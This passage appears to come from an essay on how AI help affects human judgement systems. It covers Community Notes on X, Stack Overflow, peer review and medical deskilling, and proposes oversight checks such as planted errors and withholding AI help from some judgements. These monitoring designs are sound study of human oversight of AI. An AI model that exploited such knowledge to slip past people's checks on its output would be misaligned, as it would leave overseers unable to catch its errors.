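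A site can also keep judges from influencing one another. Carro and colleagues found that small groups of people were right 62.5% of the time when they read a debate and then voted separately, up from 43.1% before the debate. When people also discussed the question after reading the debate, they took longer and their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

A site can test whether judges are still checking the assistant's advice by planting wrong advice on items whose answers it knows. Researchers, including Jabbour and colleagues, already use deliberately bad advice in experiments. The test is less useful for assessing one volunteer, because someone who accepts seven out of 20 planted mistakes could have a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 57%. But showing 20 planted mistakes to each of 100 people gives a good estimate for the whole crowd, and the site can repeat the test whenever it changes the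 assistant.

Yin and colleagues propose paying judges a bonus for correcting planted errors, which should keep them checking if they respond to money. In *Bias in the Loop*, however, common performance incentives had no effect on how well people did the task. A bonus for planted errors might work better because it rewards catching the mistakes people tend to miss, but it needs to be tested separately.

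## Whether AI help drives out the people the system needs

An AI assistant can make today's judges more accurate and still leave a system with fewer or weaker judges a few years later. *Displacement* is the loss of human participation, skill or authority when AI takes over work that people did. It can happen in four ways. People may stop contributing. They may submit judgements that AI made for them. They may lose the skill to judge, or never gain it. Or they may keep voting while whoever runs the AI decides what they vote on.

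### Writers and raters on Community Notes

Community Notes was losing writers before AI wrote many notes. Indicator (2025) counted 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and 8.4% fewer people writing in an average month. Indicator also reported that note writing was already at its lowest since the programme opened to everyone when X announced AI writers in July 2025. AI programs wrote only 93 notes in September, the month the first one started, so they can't have caused the decline.

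People then kept writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month until March 2026 while AI output grew, and Purnell concluded that AI didn't appear to be displacing them. Most of the growth in AI notes came later. In 28 days of June, the Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts. These were 41% of all proposed notes, so people and other AI programs wrote about 58,000 in that period. In September, other AI programs had written at most a tenth of all AI notes. If they wrote a tenth in June, people were still writing notes at a rate of about 57,000 a month, near the bottom of the earlier range.

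In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, which uses data up to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) estimate that around 40,000 people write at least one note in a given month. But new writers have become less likely to stay. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later. This fell to 34% for people who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% for those who started in the second half. AI could have affected only the last figure, and probably not by much.

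AI might still drive writers away by making it harder for them to get a note displayed. Indicator raised this concern in October 2025, when an early version of the analysis by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues suggested that people whose first note appeared on X were 5% more likely to write another. The newer version covers 134,525 first notes and compares writers whose note scored just above the display threshold of 0.4 with those whose note scored just below it, since luck largely determines which side such notes fall on. It is now unclear whether having a first note displayed makes people more likely to write another.

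The comparison could miss a real effect. It uses each note's final score, so some notes just below the threshold may have been displayed for a few hours before their scores fell. It also covers only people who came close to success, and someone who finds that an AI has already answered every post they wanted to correct may react differently.

In June, 42% of posts with a Helpful note had only AI notes, 30% had only human notes, and the rest had both. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as extra coverage, on posts where people saw the AI note and weren't motivated to write an alternative. But some of those people might have written a note if there had been no AI note, in which case the AI displaced them. X could test this by withholding AI notes from a random 5% of posts and checking whether people write more notes on those posts than on others. A few corrections would be delayed or missing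 as a result.

People may already be producing fewer Helpful notes. Writers other than the Community Writer seem to have produced about a sixth fewer in September 2026 than people did a year earlier. People were still proposing notes at about the old rate in June, so the drop may be due more to AI writing notes on the posts where notes succeed most easily than to people no longer writing them.

Losing raters would do more damage, because AI accounts aren't allowed to rate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count 605,000 people who write or rate in a month. At the rate in Purnell's data, about 4.8 million ratings a month, that is an average of about eight ratings per person. The number of people who have ever taken part rose from 930,000 in December 2024 to 1,408,000 in June 2026, but this total can't fall even if many people leave. A monthly count of active raters, divided by viewpoint, would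 show whether raters were leaving and which viewpoints were losing them.

### Asking a chatbot instead of the crowd

Chatbots had a much clearer effect on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the answers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to the other sites.

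Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline on Stack Overflow but none in comparable communities on Reddit. They suggest that social ties between members protected the Reddit communities. They found that the decline on Stack Overflow was concentrated among newer users, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users. Losing newcomers would be worse in the long run, because they are the future experts.

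Fewer posts don't necessarily mean a shortage of judges. If questions and the time people spend answering them both fall by a quarter, there is still as much time for each question. But the public record is damaged, because an answer in a private chat with an AI helps only one person, and nobody else can vote on it or correct it.

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resembled ChatGPT's output on the same subject with articles that didn't. After ChatGPT's release, views and edits fell more for the similar articles, but only among newly created, popular ones. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. Editors start out as readers, so fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors,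 but that hasn't obviously happened yet. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report more than 250,000 monthly editors in 2026, about six times the number of people who write community notes.

People on X can also ask Grok whether a post is true instead of relying on other users. Indicator warned in January 2026 that this could make Community Notes redundant. For now, X uses such questions to choose posts for its AI note writers. But someone satisfied with Grok's answer has less reason to sign up as a rater.

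Many visitors to Stack Overflow wanted an answer, and a chatbot gave them one faster. Volunteers who rate notes to influence what other people see can't get that influence from a chatbot, so they may be less likely to leave than people who ask questions. No study described here tests this.

### Judgements that AI makes in a person's name

A system can lose human judgement without losing any participants if they let AI do the judging. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting. Such software is usually a classifier that developers train to distinguish human from AI texts on similar subjects and then use to score new texts.

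A detector makes two kinds of error, so the share of texts it flags isn't the share that AI wrote. If it catches a share d of AI texts and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the true share is

(share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose d is 90% and the detector flags 21% of reviews. The true share is about 22% if f is 1%, but only 14% if f is 10%. Conferences can estimate f by running the detector on reviews from before ChatGPT, although people's writing may have changed since then.

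A detector that gives a good overall estimate can still be unfair to individuals. With f at 1%, it would wrongly flag about 590 of ICLR's 76,139 reviews, or one in 27 of all those it flagged. At a conference where AI wrote 1% of the reviews, more than half the flags would be wrong. The errors may also fall mostly on one group. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven early detectors, which on average flagged 61% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. Newer detectors may do much better, but a conference with reviewers from all over the world needs to check for this bias.

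Detectors also check who wrote the text, not who made the judgement. They may flag a reviewer who reads a paper carefully and asks AI to write up the verdict, but may miss one who asks AI for a verdict and puts it in their own words. A Community Notes rating is a few clicks, so there is no prose to analyse. To find raters who copy an AI, X would have to look for people who rate implausibly fast or whose mistakes closely match a particular model's.

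Many paid workers earn more by finishing sooner, which gives them a reason to use AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using an AI-text detector and keystroke records, they estimated that 33 to 46% had used a language model. The sample was small, and AI use may be lower among people who just pick the better of two answers, since they have less typing to save. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues later found that asking people not to use AI and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut its use by about half.

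Secret AI use is especially harmful when a system needs human judgements to correct a model. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, people checked 400 notes and found that the model overstated the error rate by 3.5 percentage points. If 30% of those people had copied the model's answers, the measured bias would have been only about 2.5 points, and the final estimate would have been 9.5% instead of 8.5%. Collecting more judgements wouldn't fix this, because the new ones would contain the same share of copies.

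### Skill lost and skill never gained

People who rely on AI may get worse at judging without it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four clinics in Poland that started using AI to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

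The 19 doctors were all experienced, so this would be a rapid loss of skill. But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI. The clinics also did more examinations in the second period, 1,382 in total compared with 795, so the doctors may have been rushed. And in the second period doctors found adenomas in about 25% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than they had without it in the first period. Unless the AI itself made them worse, something else must have changed, such as the patients or the workload. The study is a good reason to test for loss of skill, but it doesn't establish how much of the drop came from using AI.

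People could also fail to acquire the skill, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". Experts learn to recognise bad work partly by doing routine work and making mistakes, so firms that automate junior jobs stop training the people who would later check the AI's work. Catalini and colleagues also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the AI that replaces them.

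How serious this is depends on how people become judges. Open-source maintainers usually start by writing code for a project, and peer reviewers by writing papers. If AI does that work, future maintainers and reviewers lose their training. On Community Notes, people earn the right to write notes by rating notes well. AI writers therefore leave the raters' training in place, but make the right to write notes less valuable as a reward.

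Gan models the delay with the equation

S(t+1) = (1 − δ) × S(t) + μ × N(t − L)

S is the number of senior judges, δ the share who leave each year, N the number of newcomers, μ the share of newcomers who eventually become senior, and L the years this takes. Suppose a field has 1,000 senior judges, 3.3% leave each year, and training takes ten years. If the number of newcomers falls by a fifth today, the number of seniors stays the same for ten years. It then falls to about 940 by year 20 and 900 by year 30, on its way to 800. If the field restored the old intake only after noticing a shortage, this would take another ten years to help. The remaining seniors may also be less skilled if they did less routine work when they were young, which a headcount wouldn't show.

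The evidence that AI is reducing junior employment is mixed. Gan cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. In another study, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms adopting generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, mainly because the firms hired fewer people, while the trend in senior employment didn't change.

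However, Lambert and Schindler found that jobs exposed to AI tend to be jobs people can do from home. When they accounted for both factors, the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply and often disappeared, while the effect of remote work remained. Gan found no significant effect on young people's employment either, but couldn't observe hiring directly. Office jobs that mostly involve producing first drafts, rather than checking them, have grown more slowly since 2012, and Gan found no change in that trend after 2022.

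Even if AI has reduced junior hiring, that is only the first step in the loop. The claim is that judges will become scarcer or worse once the missing juniors would have become senior, and too little time has passed to test it. Catalini and colleagues also describe a way out, in which people practise on AI-generated exercises and learn faster than they would on the job. That seems plausible for work with quick feedback, such as finding planted bugs in code, but less so for predicting whether a line of research will matter in ten years.

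### Who decides what people judge

Raters can lose influence even if they still cast every vote, if one organisation chooses most of what they vote on. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, November 2025) reported that eight AI accounts were contributing about 10% of community notes. The AI share of notes rated Helpful then rose quickly.

| Period | Share of Helpful notes | Written by | Source |
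|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 11% | All AI writers | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | About 18% | All AI writers | Indicator |
| Early February 2026 | 22.9% | All AI writers | Indicator |
| 1 to 21 May 2026 | 50.3% | Eight AI accounts | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52% | X's Community Writer | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | 55% | X's Community Writer | DiResta and colleagues |

Until the autumn, outsiders didn't know who ran the main AI accounts. In May, Indicator attributed the growing power of AI writers to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Purnell warned in June that a few unknown operators could come to control much of what users see. X's engineers then published their paper and code, and in October DiResta and two colleagues reported that X itself ran six accounts responsible for more than 90% of AI notes. A central aim of Community Notes was to let users,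 rather than the company, decide what counts as misinformation. DiResta and colleagues argue that X has taken back much of that power.

X defends the Community Writer by saying that it only proposes notes. Miller and colleagues stress that human ratings decide which notes appear, under the same public formula that applies to everyone else's notes. The Community Writer uses the same interface and has to meet the same quotas as outside AI writers, and anyone can inspect or reuse its code. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, told Indicator that people "clearly value" AI notes.

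Raters can still keep X's own notes off display. Only about 9% of the notes the Community Writer produces, including those it deletes, become Helpful. But X has advantages over outsiders even when the rules are the same. The Community Writer drafted notes for about 240,000 posts in June. At an assumed ten cents a draft, an outsider would pay $24,000 a month to do the same. DiResta, who runs an independent AI writer for election claims, would have to pay X for access to posts that the company's engineers can use for free. X also bans outsiders from using its content or interfaces to train foundation models, while the Community Writer uses a version of Grok that X trained on Community Notes data. Outsiders can copy the code, but they apparently can't build an equivalent model in the same way.

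The rules also favour AI writers that already have many Helpful notes. An AI writer can see X's longest list of posts, or real-time ratings of its own notes, only if it has at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones in the past 90 days. Other AI writers get 64% of their notes from the shortest list, which is also the slowest. When the Community Writer and another AI program both write about a post, the Community Writer's note comes first 95% of the time.

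Raters can only approve notes that have been proposed, so an AI writer's choice of posts affects which corrections readers see. Suppose two parties are each favoured by 1,000 false posts, and raters approve a tenth of the notes they see, whichever party the post favours. If the AI proposes notes on 800 of the posts favouring the first party and 400 of those favouring the second, X will display 80 notes on the first group and 40 on the second. Readers will see twice as many corrections of posts favouring the first party, even though every rater was fair and every displayed note had support from both sides. A bridging rule is applied to each note separately, so it can't detect a bias in the choice of posts.

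No evidence described here shows that X has done this deliberately, but automatic choices already influence which subjects get notes. In Purnell's data, AI writers said a post contained manipulated media in 39% of their notes, compared with 13% for people. People often warned about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers largely ignored. AI writers also can't submit notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, and almost 18% of human notes were of this kind. X doesn't display those notes, but contributors can use them to argue that a correction is unnecessary.

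The main protection against biased selection is that people can still write a note on any post the AI ignores, but this depends on having enough human writers. If they leave, X will have more control over what raters see, even if the rating formula never changes. X also sets the quotas and lists, and it could switch off its six accounts at any time. At September's rate, that would remove more than half of all new corrections.

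A proposed note can have effects even if raters never approve it. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly said that a video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that X never displayed the note publicly, but that screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them. In Collaborative Notes, the AI also has some authority over revisions, because the system decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

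### What has to stay human

Keeping a person somewhere in the process isn't enough, because accuracy, accountability and legitimacy depend on people doing different things.

| Purpose | What people must keep doing | Early signs of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Judge a random sample without seeing the AI's answer | Lower accuracy without AI, and mistakes that increasingly match the AI's |
| Accountability | Understand decisions, and stop or reverse the AI when it is wrong | Less time per approval, and more planted errors approved |
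| Legitimacy | Make the decisions, propose items of their own and have a say in the rules | Fewer active judges or newcomers in any camp, and one operator writing most proposals |

If accuracy is the only concern, people need to make only enough independent judgements to reveal where the AI goes wrong and to keep their ability to judge without it. A site could serve both purposes by withholding AI help on one item in 20. If help cuts the time for a judgement from six minutes to three, withholding it this often makes the average judgement only 5% longer than if help were always given. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 80% to 75%, the site would need about 1,100 unaided judgements in each period it compares. A crowd the size of Community Notes could supply that many in an hour, but a software project with five maintainers couldn't do so in a year.

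Accountability needs fewer people, but they need time and real power. How often reviewers overrule the AI isn't enough to show whether they are checking its work, because the rate can fall when the AI improves or when reviewers stop checking. Planted errors distinguish the two. If reviewers overrule the AI less but still catch as many planted errors, they are probably still paying attention. A small project would have to pool the results over many months.

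Legitimacy is the hardest to preserve with a small sample of human work, because it depends on who takes part as well as whether the verdicts are right. A random panel of 400 people could measure the accuracy of community notes very well, but readers may not accept its verdicts as the crowd's. X could publish the number of active raters on each side, the share of newcomers who return, and who operates each AI account. It could also publish a random sample of posts for which the Community Writer drafted a note but didn't submit it. Outsiders could then check whether the AI holds back more notes that correct one party than the other, or more notes on posts by X's owner than on posts by ordinary users.

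Most of these measures can get worse while the system seems to be doing well. The daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, and it could keep rising while human writers leave and raters start copying an assistant. Surveys of trust may also detect problems late, since most readers see only the finished note and don't know who wrote it. The share of newcomers who return can change within months, long before there are too few experienced judges.
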